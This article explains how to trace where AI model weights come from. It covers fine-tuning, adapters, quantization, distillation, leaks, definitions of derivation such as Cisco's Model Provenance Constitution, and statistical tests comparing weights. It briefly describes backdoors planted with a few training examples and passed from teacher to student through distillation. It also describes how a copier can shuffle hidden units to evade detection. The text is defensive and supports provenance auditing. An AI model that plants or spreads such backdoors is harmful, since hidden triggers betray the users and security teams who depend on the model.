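# Tracing the Origin of AI Models: Derived Weights, Copied Abilities, Theft and Open Release

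## How AI models are made, altered and copied

Tracing the origin of an AI model means finding out which earlier models its makers built it from, which models' abilities they copied, and where copies of it have gone since. The question comes up because copying or adapting someone else's large model costs far less than training one. A product sold under one name can therefore contain another organisation's work, with or without permission. Investigators can compare the numbers inside two models or the answers they give, look for marks a developer planted before release, or go through documents and logs.

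A language model consists of an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture specifies the number of layers, the width of each, and which operations happen in which order. The weights are the learned numbers used in those operations, and a model can have from millions of them to more than a trillion. The model represents text as lists of numbers, each layer multiplies those lists by its weights, and the model then outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The evidence of a model's ancestry is mostly in its weights. A shared architecture is poor evidence of common origin because developers often reuse published ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) identified nine independently trained models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2.

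### Training from a random start

Before training, the developer fills the weights with random numbers. The training software then runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers save checkpoints (copies of the weights at one moment) during training. Pythia is a research suite whose developers published everything. They trained each model for 143,000 steps and saved 154 checkpoints, the earliest from step 0, when the weights were still random.

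Repeating the same training procedure with a different random seed produces different weights. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained five small Pythia sizes nine more times each with the same data and code. They changed only the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, which here determined the starting weights and the make-up of each batch. Apart from two outliers, the runs had similar test accuracy, but their individual answers varied more. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger models may be more alike across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the output probabilities of larger models converged again late in training, while those of smaller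 models never did. Two models can therefore behave alike without sharing any weights.

The weights differ partly because of symmetry. Each layer contains many interchangeable hidden units (intermediate values that the layer computes), and the random starting weights, rather than the training data, determine which unit takes on which job.

Fixing the seed does not fully solve this, because computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the last digits of the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parallel pieces and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. The differences are tiny, but training amplifies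 them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and this alone produced a substantially different final model.

Training can be repeated exactly with enough effort. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 1.61 billion parameters, or weights, whose every training step anyone can replay, bit for bit, on several kinds of ordinary hardware. They had to write their own mathematical operations, which add numbers in the same order on all hardware, as well as their own random-number scheme and data loader. Few developers do anything like this. So in practice, if two supposedly independent models have closely matching weights, chance and shared training data are poor explanations.

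### Ways of altering a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually far less data than the original training used. How much it changes the weights depends on the method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and is trained to favor those that score highly. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, still had 86% of its base model's weights.

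Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small add-on. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W₀ and learn two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with

W = W₀ + BA.

A square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 (four columns in B, four rows in A) together hold about 98,000. For GPT-3 as a whole, storing only the adapter cut the file that a developer must keep for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The developer can distribute the adapter separately, in which case it does nothing without its base model, or add BA to W₀ and distribute an ordinary-looking full model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes that one server can keep many adapters in memory with a single copy of the base model, so a dozen models that look separate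 to customers may be one set of weights with a dozen adapters.

Continued pretraining starts from a model's finished weights and resumes the original kind of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It differs from fine-tuning mainly in scale, and it can change every weight. Llemma, a mathematics model built on Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, which Zhu and colleagues put at 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Developers often use these methods in sequence. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, started from Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued its pretraining on mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning to all the weights.

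Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes a common family of formats in which the software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a small whole number. Multiplying that number by the scale gives roughly the original weight. If the scale is 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 3, which converts back to 0.15. Quantization therefore changes almost every weight slightly, without further training.

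Pruning removes weights from a model. A developer can set a share of the weights to zero, as Thakur and Khoury (2026) did in *Training Leaves Traces* to make test copies of small language models with 30%, 50% and 70% pruning. A developer can also cut out whole units and layers, which also changes the architecture. Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make the starting weights of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and Zhu and colleagues worked out from the weights which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from.

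Merging combines two or more models by taking a weighted sum of their corresponding weights. The models are usually related, since their matrices have to match in shape. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes the same method for adapters. A merged model resembles each of its parents only in part, so a yes-or-no answer about whether it derives from a given model can mislead.

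Distillation can transfer abilities from one model to another without copying any weights. A developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to reproduce them. Thakur and Khoury stress that a student that started from its own random weights is not a descendant of the teacher's weights, even if it gains abilities from the teacher.

### Four routes to a new holder

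A model or its abilities can reach someone new through open release, licensed or hosted access, theft, a leak, or distillation over an API (the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts to a model on the provider's machines and receives answers).

In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The starting point is well documented, with a dated page, a licence, and reference files to compare with any suspect model. There is very little record of what happens afterwards, because a downloader can alter and rename the model on private machines without telling anyone. In 2024 a team released a model called Llama3-V without properly crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the open model it came from. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model after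 public scrutiny.

Under licensed or hosted access, the owner or an authorised host lets a customer use or train the model on agreed terms. This leaves traces in contracts, accounts, billing records and sometimes stray technical details, as with Cursor's Composer 2. Cursor's launch post in March 2026 did not mention Moonshot's Kimi, but VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer had routed the product's traffic through a local proxy and read the model's identifier in an outgoing request. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. The developer found the connection without analysing any weights, but the identifier could not show what Cursor had done to the model or on what terms, and the companies supplied those facts.

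An outside attacker or someone who already has access can steal or leak a model's weights. The evidence is in the owner's access logs, if it kept them, and in the weights, if they surface. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner. The leaked weights also allowed Zhu and colleagues to confirm that Mistral had derived Miqu from Meta's Llama 2-70B. Outsiders cannot make such checks if a thief keeps the weights private.

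Distillation over an API transfers no file. If the student model started from unrelated weights, comparing the two models' weights will not reveal the distillation. The remaining evidence is the provider's logs of who sent which prompts, and any resemblance between the student's answers and the original model's. The logs are private to the provider, and a customer can spread its prompts over many accounts.

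### What a hash can identify

The simplest way to check whether two files are identical is to compare their cryptographic hashes. Each hash is a short string computed from a file of any size (64 characters in SHA-256, a common standard). The same bytes always give the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. If a suspect file has the same hash as a published checkpoint, the two are identical for all practical purposes.

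The same property makes hashes useless for finding altered copies. Changing the last binary digit of one weight out of a trillion gives a completely different hash, with no sign that all the other weights match. Someone copying a model can also change its hash without retraining, by reordering the hidden units of a layer and rearranging the matrices on either side to match. The resulting model computes the same function as the original.

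Legitimate processing also causes hash mismatches. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of quantized models and found that none recorded the software environment the publisher had used to make the files. They then tried to recreate the main 4-bit files from four repositories that did disclose their other inputs, but could not reproduce any of them exactly from the published information alone. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, a missing detail of the quantization recipe, they matched seven of the eight target files exactly on standard PC processors. A hash mismatch therefore shows only that two files differ somewhere. It isn't evidence that the models are unrelated, and it is only weak evidence of tampering.

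### Access and error

Finding altered copies requires testing models for similarity, and the possible tests depend on the investigator's access. An investigator with weight access can inspect the weights directly, as anyone who downloads Llama 2 can. Someone with query access can only send prompts and read answers, like a customer of a closed commercial model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these white-box and black-box access, and uses "grey-box" for partial views of a model's internals.

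Such a test produces a score, which means little until one knows how unrelated models score. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a 10% or 20% match between two models' answers proves nothing by itself, so its method compares the match with those of a set of control models. The result is usually reported as a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the two models were unrelated. If one unrelated pair in a hundred would score at least as high as the suspect pair, the p-value is 0.01.

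A false positive occurs when a test identifies two unrelated models as related, which can happen if both learned from similar text and so give similar answers. A false negative occurs when a test misses a real relationship. Zhu and colleagues report that one of their own tests is unlikely to detect a copied model if someone fine-tunes it and then shuffles its hidden units. A stricter threshold for declaring models related reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

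A p-value of 0.01 means that an unrelated model would produce a result at least this extreme about 1% of the time, not that there is a 99% chance the suspect is a copy. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, five of which are derivatives, and flags every p-value below 0.01. About ten of the 995 unrelated models will be flagged by chance, so even if the test catches all five derivatives, most of the flags will be wrong. A low p-value is much stronger evidence against a single model that was already under suspicion for other reasons.

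### Who asks, and why

Licensors want to know whether someone has used their weights in breach of the licence, for example by selling a model released for non-commercial use or by leaving out the required credit. They may have to accuse someone publicly, so a false positive would do them serious harm.

If a base model turns out to contain a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret input sets off), security teams need to find every derivative that might have inherited it. They would probably accept ten needless checks to avoid missing one affected model. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

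Buyers want to know what they are paying for, and whose licence and flaws come with it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that customers were asking which model Composer 2 was built on. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been "a miss". Governments are concerned with accountability. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe regulators' interest in a transparent chain of custody, which would let an authority trace a rebranded model back to the organisation that trained it. An authority may have little other information about open-weight models, because the original developer cannot easily monitor how people use downloaded copies.

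## What it means for one model to be derived from another

Two reviewers can agree on every fact about how two models were made and still disagree about whether one is derived from the other. A licensor may only want to know whether someone reused its weights, while a government worried about foreign dependence may also want to know which models generated the training data. Researchers and companies have proposed several definitions, which differ most over models trained on another model's answers.

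*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, uses the narrowest definition. Its annotators counted a model as derived only if it started from another model's weights and was then further trained, quantized or merged. Reusing an architecture or code did not count, and the list of qualifying changes did not include distillation.

### The Model Provenance Constitution

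In 2026 the networking and security company Cisco published a much more detailed definition, the Model Provenance Constitution. By provenance it means only where a model's trained weights came from, so far as anyone can verify that. It links two models when the weights of one helped to produce the weights of the other, directly or through models in between, and in no other case. Any one of five conditions is enough:

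- Direct descent: the developer started training from a trained checkpoint of the other model.
- Indirect descent: the developer distilled the model from the other one.
- Mechanical transformation: someone quantized, pruned, merged or converted the weights.
- Identity: the two files are the same, byte for byte.
- Transitivity: some sequence of these steps leads from one model to the other.

Derivation is transitive, so a model can be derived from another through several steps. If one developer fine-tunes Llama 2, a second merges the result with another model, and a third quantizes the merged model, the final model is still derived from Llama 2.

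Cisco also lists nine mechanisms that create such links. They include fine-tuning, adapters and merging, as well as some that are easily overlooked, such as changing a model's vocabulary or restructuring it while keeping some of its weights.

Cisco's eight exclusions cover pairs of models that look related but have no chain of weights between them. Open LLaMA is unlinked to Llama 2 because its developers trained it from scratch, although the two share an architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B are also unlinked, despite the shared name. A shared training objective doesn't count as a link, nor does a design that two teams reached separately. Cisco argues that a broader rule could extend one model's licence to a whole architecture family and give auditors too many false positives. However, the first stage of its own Model Provenance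 Kit applies a looser test, classifying two models with identical architecture specifications as related before loading any weights, although the tool correctly separated Open LLaMA from Llama 2 in Cisco's benchmark.

The Constitution also specifies what counts as evidence of derivation. A reviewer may rely on official documentation that names the parent and the method, on verification of the checkpoints (matching hashes, a layer-by-layer comparison, or a derivation script that others can rerun), or on third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Similar names and architectures are not enough. If the evidence is ambiguous, the reviewer labels the pair independent. Cisco argues that a false accusation has immediate consequences, such as a licensing claim or a security notice, whereas manual review and audits can still catch a missed link.

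Labelling a model "independent" until someone shows a link suits licensors better than security teams, for whom missing a link is worse than wrongly claiming one. It also favours developers who disclose nothing, because a model with no published history and weights that nobody can inspect gets the same label as one trained from scratch.

### Independence of the starting weights

Zhu and colleagues define independence statistically. They describe each model's final weights θ as the result of applying a training procedure A to starting weights θ⁰:

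θ₁ = A₁(θ₁⁰), θ₂ = A₂(θ₂⁰).

The training procedure A includes the data, its order and every other choice the developer made. The definition treats A as fixed and only the starting weights as random. Two models are independent if their finished weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are independent random variables, which follows if the developers drew the starting weights independently. A fine-tuned model and its base model don't meet this condition, because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's finished weights.

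Non-independence between two models has no direction. Two separate fine-tunes of Llama 2, for example, are not independent, though neither derives from the other. Evidence against independence therefore points to shared weights somewhere in the two models' histories, but it doesn't show who copied whom. To establish that, an investigator needs other evidence, such as dated checkpoints.

A distilled student counts as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights. It still depends on the teacher in the ordinary sense, since a different teacher would have produced a different student, but the definition treats the teacher's answers as part of the fixed training data. This is a convention, though a sensible one for comparing weights. The team's main test for models of the same architecture uses the order of the hidden units. Reordering the teacher's hidden units does not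 change its answers, so a student trained only on those answers cannot have learned the order.

In the later paper *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same Stanford researchers, take a different approach. They imagine a developer, Alice, who shuffles her training data, and a second party, Bob, who has a model or a piece of text. They ask whether Bob's model or text is independent of Alice's randomised training run, in particular of the order in which her model saw its examples. Text written by Alice's model is not independent of that run, so in principle a model trained on that text isn't either, even if no test could detect the dependence.

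This second definition can also link models that have no weights in common, if their developers used the same data in the same shuffled order. Testing for such a link can also indicate which dataset a model was trained on. According to its documentation, the Pythia model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on text with duplicates removed. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found such a strong correlation with the order of the original, unfiltered dataset (a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰) that they concluded its developers had probably used that dataset instead.

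### Counting every material dependence

The widest definition counts anything that materially shaped a model, including its data and teachers. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, a joint study by Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, describe a model's supply chain as a graph. It connects the model to datasets, base weights, teachers, reward models (which score answers during training), code, infrastructure and organisations. They use the term "provenance entanglement" for the condition in which these dependencies cross company and national borders despite what the release label suggests. They separate six kinds of fact about a supply chain:

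- Organisational attribution: who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model.
- Model-weight provenance: which earlier checkpoints its weights came from, and through which steps.
- Data provenance: where the training and evaluation data came from and how people changed it.
- Model-mediated training influence: which other models wrote training text, labels, critiques or reasoning traces for it, or supplied reward signals.
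- Operational control: who hosts the model, updates it or keeps technical authority over it.
- Behavioural characteristics: which other models it measurably resembles.

AceReason-Nemotron-7B shows why a model's publisher, the source of its weights, its teacher and its operator need to be identified separately. NVIDIA published it, and its documented parent is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The parent's base weights came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and its teacher was a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Someone who downloads AceReason and runs it on a private server has operational control, and the three companies may have no access to it. Whether it counts as an American or a Chinese model depends on which of these facts a buyer cares about. NVIDIA has also documented its use of Qwen models to generate training data, so even an NVIDIA model with no Qwen weights may have learned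 from text that Qwen models wrote.

Chang and colleagues reserve the term "model provenance" for the Constitution's narrower relation, and treat behavioural resemblance as possible evidence of a link. They also measured how far Nemotron models resemble Qwen models. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) uses lineage more broadly, treating the teacher as part of a distilled model's ancestry. It presents a method for tracing the output of distilled models, including DeepSeek's Qwen-based one, back to the upstream models it came from.

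A wide definition is useful for questions about inherited flaws, because a model can inherit flaws without inheriting weights. Chang and colleagues cite work in which specially constructed backdoors passed from teacher to student through distillation. But a wide definition also links too many models. Many models share web text, and some of that text came from other models, so the answer to whether one model depends on another would nearly always be yes. The question then becomes whether the dependence is "material", which outsiders can rarely judge because developers disclose so little about their data. The graph is more useful if it labels each connection instead of reducing them all to one answer.

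### The definitions applied to hard cases

The table applies the three main definitions to five hard cases, plus a sixth in which the models had the same random start.

| Case | Model Provenance Constitution | Zhu and colleagues | Any material dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained further until little of the original behaviour remains | Linked | Not independent | Dependent, if the old weights still matter |
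| A merge of five parents | Linked to all five | Not independent of any of the five | Dependent on all five, and on their data and teachers |
| A new language model with a borrowed vision encoder | Encoder linked, language model not | Encoder not independent, language model independent | Dependent |
| A student with its own random start, trained on a teacher's answers | Linked if this is formal distillation, not if it is synthetic data alone | Independent | Dependent |
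| Two models trained on the same data from different random starts | Not linked | Independent | Both depend on the data, neither on the other |
| Two models trained separately from the same random start | Not linked | Not independent | Both depend on the shared start, neither on the other |

The case in the first row is plausible. Zhu and colleagues compared models' probabilities for the next token and found that CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did from each other. A definition based on behaviour would have treated the independent pair as more closely related. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a limit, defining a derived model as one made through "lighter customizations" such as fine-tuning or quantization. It's unclear whether Llemma's 750 billion further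 tokens of training would count as light. With any fixed cut-off, a copier would also know how much extra training was enough to avoid having the model classed as derived. Without a limit, though, a link may eventually mean very little in practice. Chang and colleagues point out that ancestry shows how a flaw could have been passed on, but someone still has to test whether the flaw is there.

Saying that a merged model is "linked" to its parents doesn't show how much each one contributed. If a developer gives one parent a weight of 0.96 in the sum and four others 0.01 each, all five are equally linked. Qiu and colleagues at least drop the assumption of a single parent and define the correct answer as the set of all candidate models from which the target descends, which may be empty. In a chain from A to B to C to D, the true ancestors of D are A, B and C.

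In January 2026, the South Korean government had to rule on Naver Cloud's use of a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers that a language model can process. The Ministry of Science and ICT was selecting teams for a state-supported project to build domestic foundation models. According to Digital Today, its guidance required a team to do everything from model design to pre-training, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. A Naver Cloud representative told The Asia Business Daily, in *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, that the encoder was "a kind of tool" and that Naver could switch to its own.

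The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud anyway. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) explains that the company would have advanced on scores alone. In the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry accepted that external encoders are common but objected that Naver had used the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. By that reasoning, some further training of the encoder might have helped Naver's case. It would have made no difference under the Constitution, which still links a fine-tuned copy to the original. But The Asia Business Daily also reported a stricter version of the ministry's rule that required teams to reinitialise the weights and retrain them on their own data. The ministry said it would refine the standard for the next round by varying scores according to how much of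 the training a team did itself.

Defining derivation for each part of a model avoids some of this trouble. Zhu and colleagues define a submodel as a component with its own subset of the weights, and compare components separately. They tested StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose developers took some of its layers from Mistral's 7B model, and found signs that the two models share weights in the embedding layer (which turns tokens into lists of numbers) and in some of the attention matrices. For Naver's model, a similar comparison would show that the encoder came from Qwen and the language model did not, but whether that makes the whole product foreign is a policy question.

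Training on the same data is an easier case. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on one dataset, with different starting weights and data orders, and comparing the weights gave the scattered scores expected of unrelated models. The text such models write may still show which one wrote it. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that tried to tell models apart by their text when only the starting weights or only the data order differed, and concludes that real-world training is unlikely to remove such traces completely.

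The Constitution and the statistical definition conflict when two models share a random start. The Constitution excludes separate runs with a shared seed because a seed is not a set of trained weights. But if the two models also have the same architecture and initialisation code, the seed can give them identical starting weights, and then they are not independent in Zhu and colleagues' sense. This could happen innocently if two teams run the same published code with its default seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that preferences for particular tokens, fixed by the random starting weights, remain detectable throughout training. A test based on these preferences could correctly detect the shared start, but someone could mistake that result for proof of copying.

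### Distillation and synthetic data

The Constitution is weakest in its treatment of student models. Under its rules, formal distillation creates a link between models, but training on synthetic data alone currently does not, as Chang and colleagues note. Yet one standard form of distillation is training on synthetic data.

Suppose q is the teacher's probability distribution and p the student's. In word-level distillation, the developer shows the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token v at each position t of a text y, and minimises

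−Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₍<t₎) log p(v | x, y₍<t₎),

where x is the prompt and y₍<t₎ is the text so far. In sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), the teacher writes a complete answer ŷ and the student trains on it like any other text, minimising −log p(ŷ | x). *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), which compares the two methods in machine translation, describes the second as training on synthetic targets.

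With enough sampled answers, both methods push the student towards the same result. Suppose a teacher answers a question "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. A developer can train the student on those two probabilities, or sample 1,000 answers and train it on roughly 700 yeses and 300 noes. Either way, the student does best by learning to answer "yes" 70% of the time. Training on the probabilities takes fewer examples, because each one carries more information.

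One could draw the line at access to probabilities, which would at least be clear. It would also exclude much of what developers now call distillation. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes fine-tuning on teacher-written text as the current way to distil long reasoning, and traces it back to Kim and Rush. Drawing the line at the teacher's share of the training signal is no easier. Kim and Rush also tried mixing the two sources, with a loss of the form

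L = (1 − α) L_data + α L_teacher,

where α can take any value from 0 (no teacher) to 1 (only the teacher). Nothing in the mathematics makes one value the point where synthetic data becomes distillation.

The best defence of Cisco's line between distillation and synthetic data is practical, and rests on the developer's purpose. A developer who distils a model picks a particular teacher and tries to reproduce what it does, which is a definite event that can be documented and that a licensor can object to. The source of synthetic data is often harder to pin down. A developer may pool and filter text from several models, or collect machine-written web pages without knowing which model wrote them. If all of that counted as derivation, a security team could have to review nearly everything it runs after a warning about one popular model. If purpose is the test, a developer who fine-tunes a student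 on a large set of one model's answers to copy its abilities is distilling, even if the developer calls the answers synthetic data.

This rule seems workable when developers document their models honestly. It works much less well for unauthorised copying, because the developer has a strong incentive to describe the teacher's answers as one data source among many, which makes the student more likely to be classed as independent by default. Comparing weights won't settle whether the student was derived from the teacher if the student was trained from its own random initial weights.

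Cisco itself lists synthetic-data pipelines among the open questions that may require revisions. It would be simpler to move distillation out of weight provenance and into model-mediated training influence, the category where Chang and colleagues already put synthetic data. "Derivative" would then mean that a model inherited weights, and a separate entry would list its teacher models and roughly how much of the training data each one generated. However, a security team tracing a backdoor would have to check both records.

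## Comparing the weights of two models

Anyone who can download two models can subtract one set of weights from the other, but the size of the difference by itself is weak evidence of whether the models are related. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the weights of some related models were further apart than those of some unrelated ones. Their permutation test shuffles one model to work out how close the two would be if they were unrelated.

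### The permutation test

The test uses the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In a Llama-type model, such a layer computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux).

Here x is the list of numbers that represents a token, G ("gate"), U ("up") and D ("down") are weight matrices, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit has one row in G, one row in U and one column in D. Swapping units 3 and 7 in all three matrices doesn't change the output, because D adds up the same terms in a different order.

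The order of a model's units is random. Developers draw every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, and standard training methods update a unit in the same way regardless of its position. If units 3 and 7 had started out swapped, training would have produced the same model with those two units swapped. Every reordered copy of the finished model was therefore as likely to come out of training as the model itself, so an investigator can simulate thousands of alternative training runs by shuffling the units in the model's file.

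In the simplest version, the investigator measures the distance between the two models, shuffles the first model's units many times, and measures the distance again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the real order is nothing special, and its distance is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. If the real order gives the smallest distance out of 100 (the original and 99 shuffles), the p-value is 0.01. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut:

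1. Compute the cosine similarity between each unit's row of U in one model and each unit's row of U in the other. It is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and close to 0 for most unrelated rows.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairing keeps the units in order, using Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's.
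4. Convert r into a p-value for the layer, and combine the p-values of all the layers.

Suppose a layer has five units. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but has no tendency to reorder them, so unit 1 of a derivative still pairs with unit 1 of its base model, and so on, which gives r = 1. For two unrelated models, all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings are equally likely, so the chance of getting the exact order is 1/120, or about 0.8%. If the pairing swaps units 4 and 5, r is 0.9. Five of the 120 pairings give an r at least that high (the exact order and the four swaps of neighbours), so the p-value is 5/120, or about 4%.

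Real layers are much larger. Each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, and the chance of an exact match is below 10⁻³⁰⁸ with only 171. The order of units in one layer is independent of the order in another, so each layer counts as a separate test. Two layers with p-values of 0.01 each give a combined p-value of about 0.001.

A theorem guarantees that the test's p-value is valid if the first model meets two conditions. Its starting weights must be equally likely in any order, and training from a reordered start must lead to the same finished model with its units reordered in the same way. If the second model is independent of the first, the p-value from T shuffles is then equally likely to be 1/(T + 1), 2/(T + 1) and so on up to 1. Independent models therefore produce a p-value of 0.01 or lower at most 1% of the time, regardless of the training data or the measure of similarity.

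The usual training methods meet these conditions, though a method that set each unit's learning rate according to its position would violate them. The simplest form of the theorem doesn't cover dropout, which switches off random units during training, but Zhu and colleagues prove a version that does. Developers of language models also rarely use dropout now.

Neither condition depends on how the second developer trained its model. The randomness comes entirely from the first model's random initialization, and a developer who never had access to that model could not have guessed the order of its units. The owner of a model can therefore test a suspect model without trusting its developer. The accused developer does have to trust the accuser, because an accuser with both models could reorder its own model's units to line up with the suspect's and get a tiny p-value even if the models were unrelated.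 A hash of the accuser's weights, published before the suspect model existed, would rule this out.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share the architecture of Llama 2-7B. Public documentation showed that 69 of the pairs were related. Each of these had a p-value of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. They included the pair of Llama 2 and Llemma, even though Llemma was trained on 750 billion further tokens. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theorem predicts. For example, the p-value was 0.60 for Llama 2 and the original Llama, and 0.36 for Llama 2 and Open LLaMA.

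Even plain distance worked when compared with 99 shuffles, giving every related pair the lowest possible p-value, 0.01. The earlier work probably found distance unreliable because it used raw distances, which depend on how large each model's weights are and how long each model trained.

### When a copier shuffles the units

A copier can defeat the permutation test in seconds by reordering the units of the copied model. The pairing step may still find each unit's true partner, but the partners are now in random positions. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2-7B by changing its weights without altering any of its answers, then compared it with the original. The p-value was 0.52, as one might expect from an unrelated model.

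Their alignment test does not rely on the original order of the hidden units. The investigator runs the same text through both models and records the values that G and U produce for each hidden unit. The investigator then pairs the units of the two models, once by their G values and once by their U values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. A copier has to move a unit's row in G and its row in U together, since otherwise the layer multiplies the wrong numbers. If the copier puts five units in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, that order appears in both pairings. In unrelated models, the two pairings should agree only by chance.

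No theorem guarantees this test's p-values. Training shapes a unit's row in G and its row in U together, so the two pairings might partly agree even for unrelated models. The evidence against such agreement is empirical. Scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were close to evenly spread between 0 and 1, while every related pair scored at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, as did the disguised copy of Llama 2-7B. Many of the 141 pairs compare different fine-tunes of the same few base models, so they amount to fewer than 141 independent trials. Even 141 independent trials could confirm the scores only down to about 1%. A score of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is therefore very strong evidence that two models are related, but it isn't literally a probability.

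Two models trained on the same data are a harder test. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on one dataset from different random starts. The alignment score was 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.03 after 18 billion. The last value could easily be chance, but the score fell at each measurement, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training. The experiment is worth repeating with fully trained models, in case shared data slowly pushes both rows of a unit towards the same function in each model.

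The team also replaced the feed-forward layers of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2-7B, one at a time. They gave each new layer random weights, trained it to reproduce the old layer's outputs, and compared it with the matching layer of Llama 2-7B. The score was below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for 31 of the 32 layers. It was still about 10⁻²⁶ for the remaining layer, where the replacement had not learned to imitate the original well.

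This makes the test hard to evade, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. A retrained layer inherits the old layer's behaviour but none of its weights, so a very low score doesn't always mean that someone copied the weights. Ordinary distillation probably leaves a much weaker trace, because a student trained on a model's answers never sees the outputs of its individual layers, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

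Because the alignment test works on single layers, it can also show where each part of a model came from. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers and the pruned Llama 3.2-3B has 28. Zhu and colleagues compared all 896 pairs of layers between the two models and counted scores below 0.0001 as matches. Chance would produce about 0.09 matches. All 28 layers of the smaller model matched a layer of the larger one, in the same order, and the larger model's layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no match. Meta had apparently removed every sixth layer, starting with the eleventh. Within the first layer, the 8,192 surviving units came from throughout the original 14,336.

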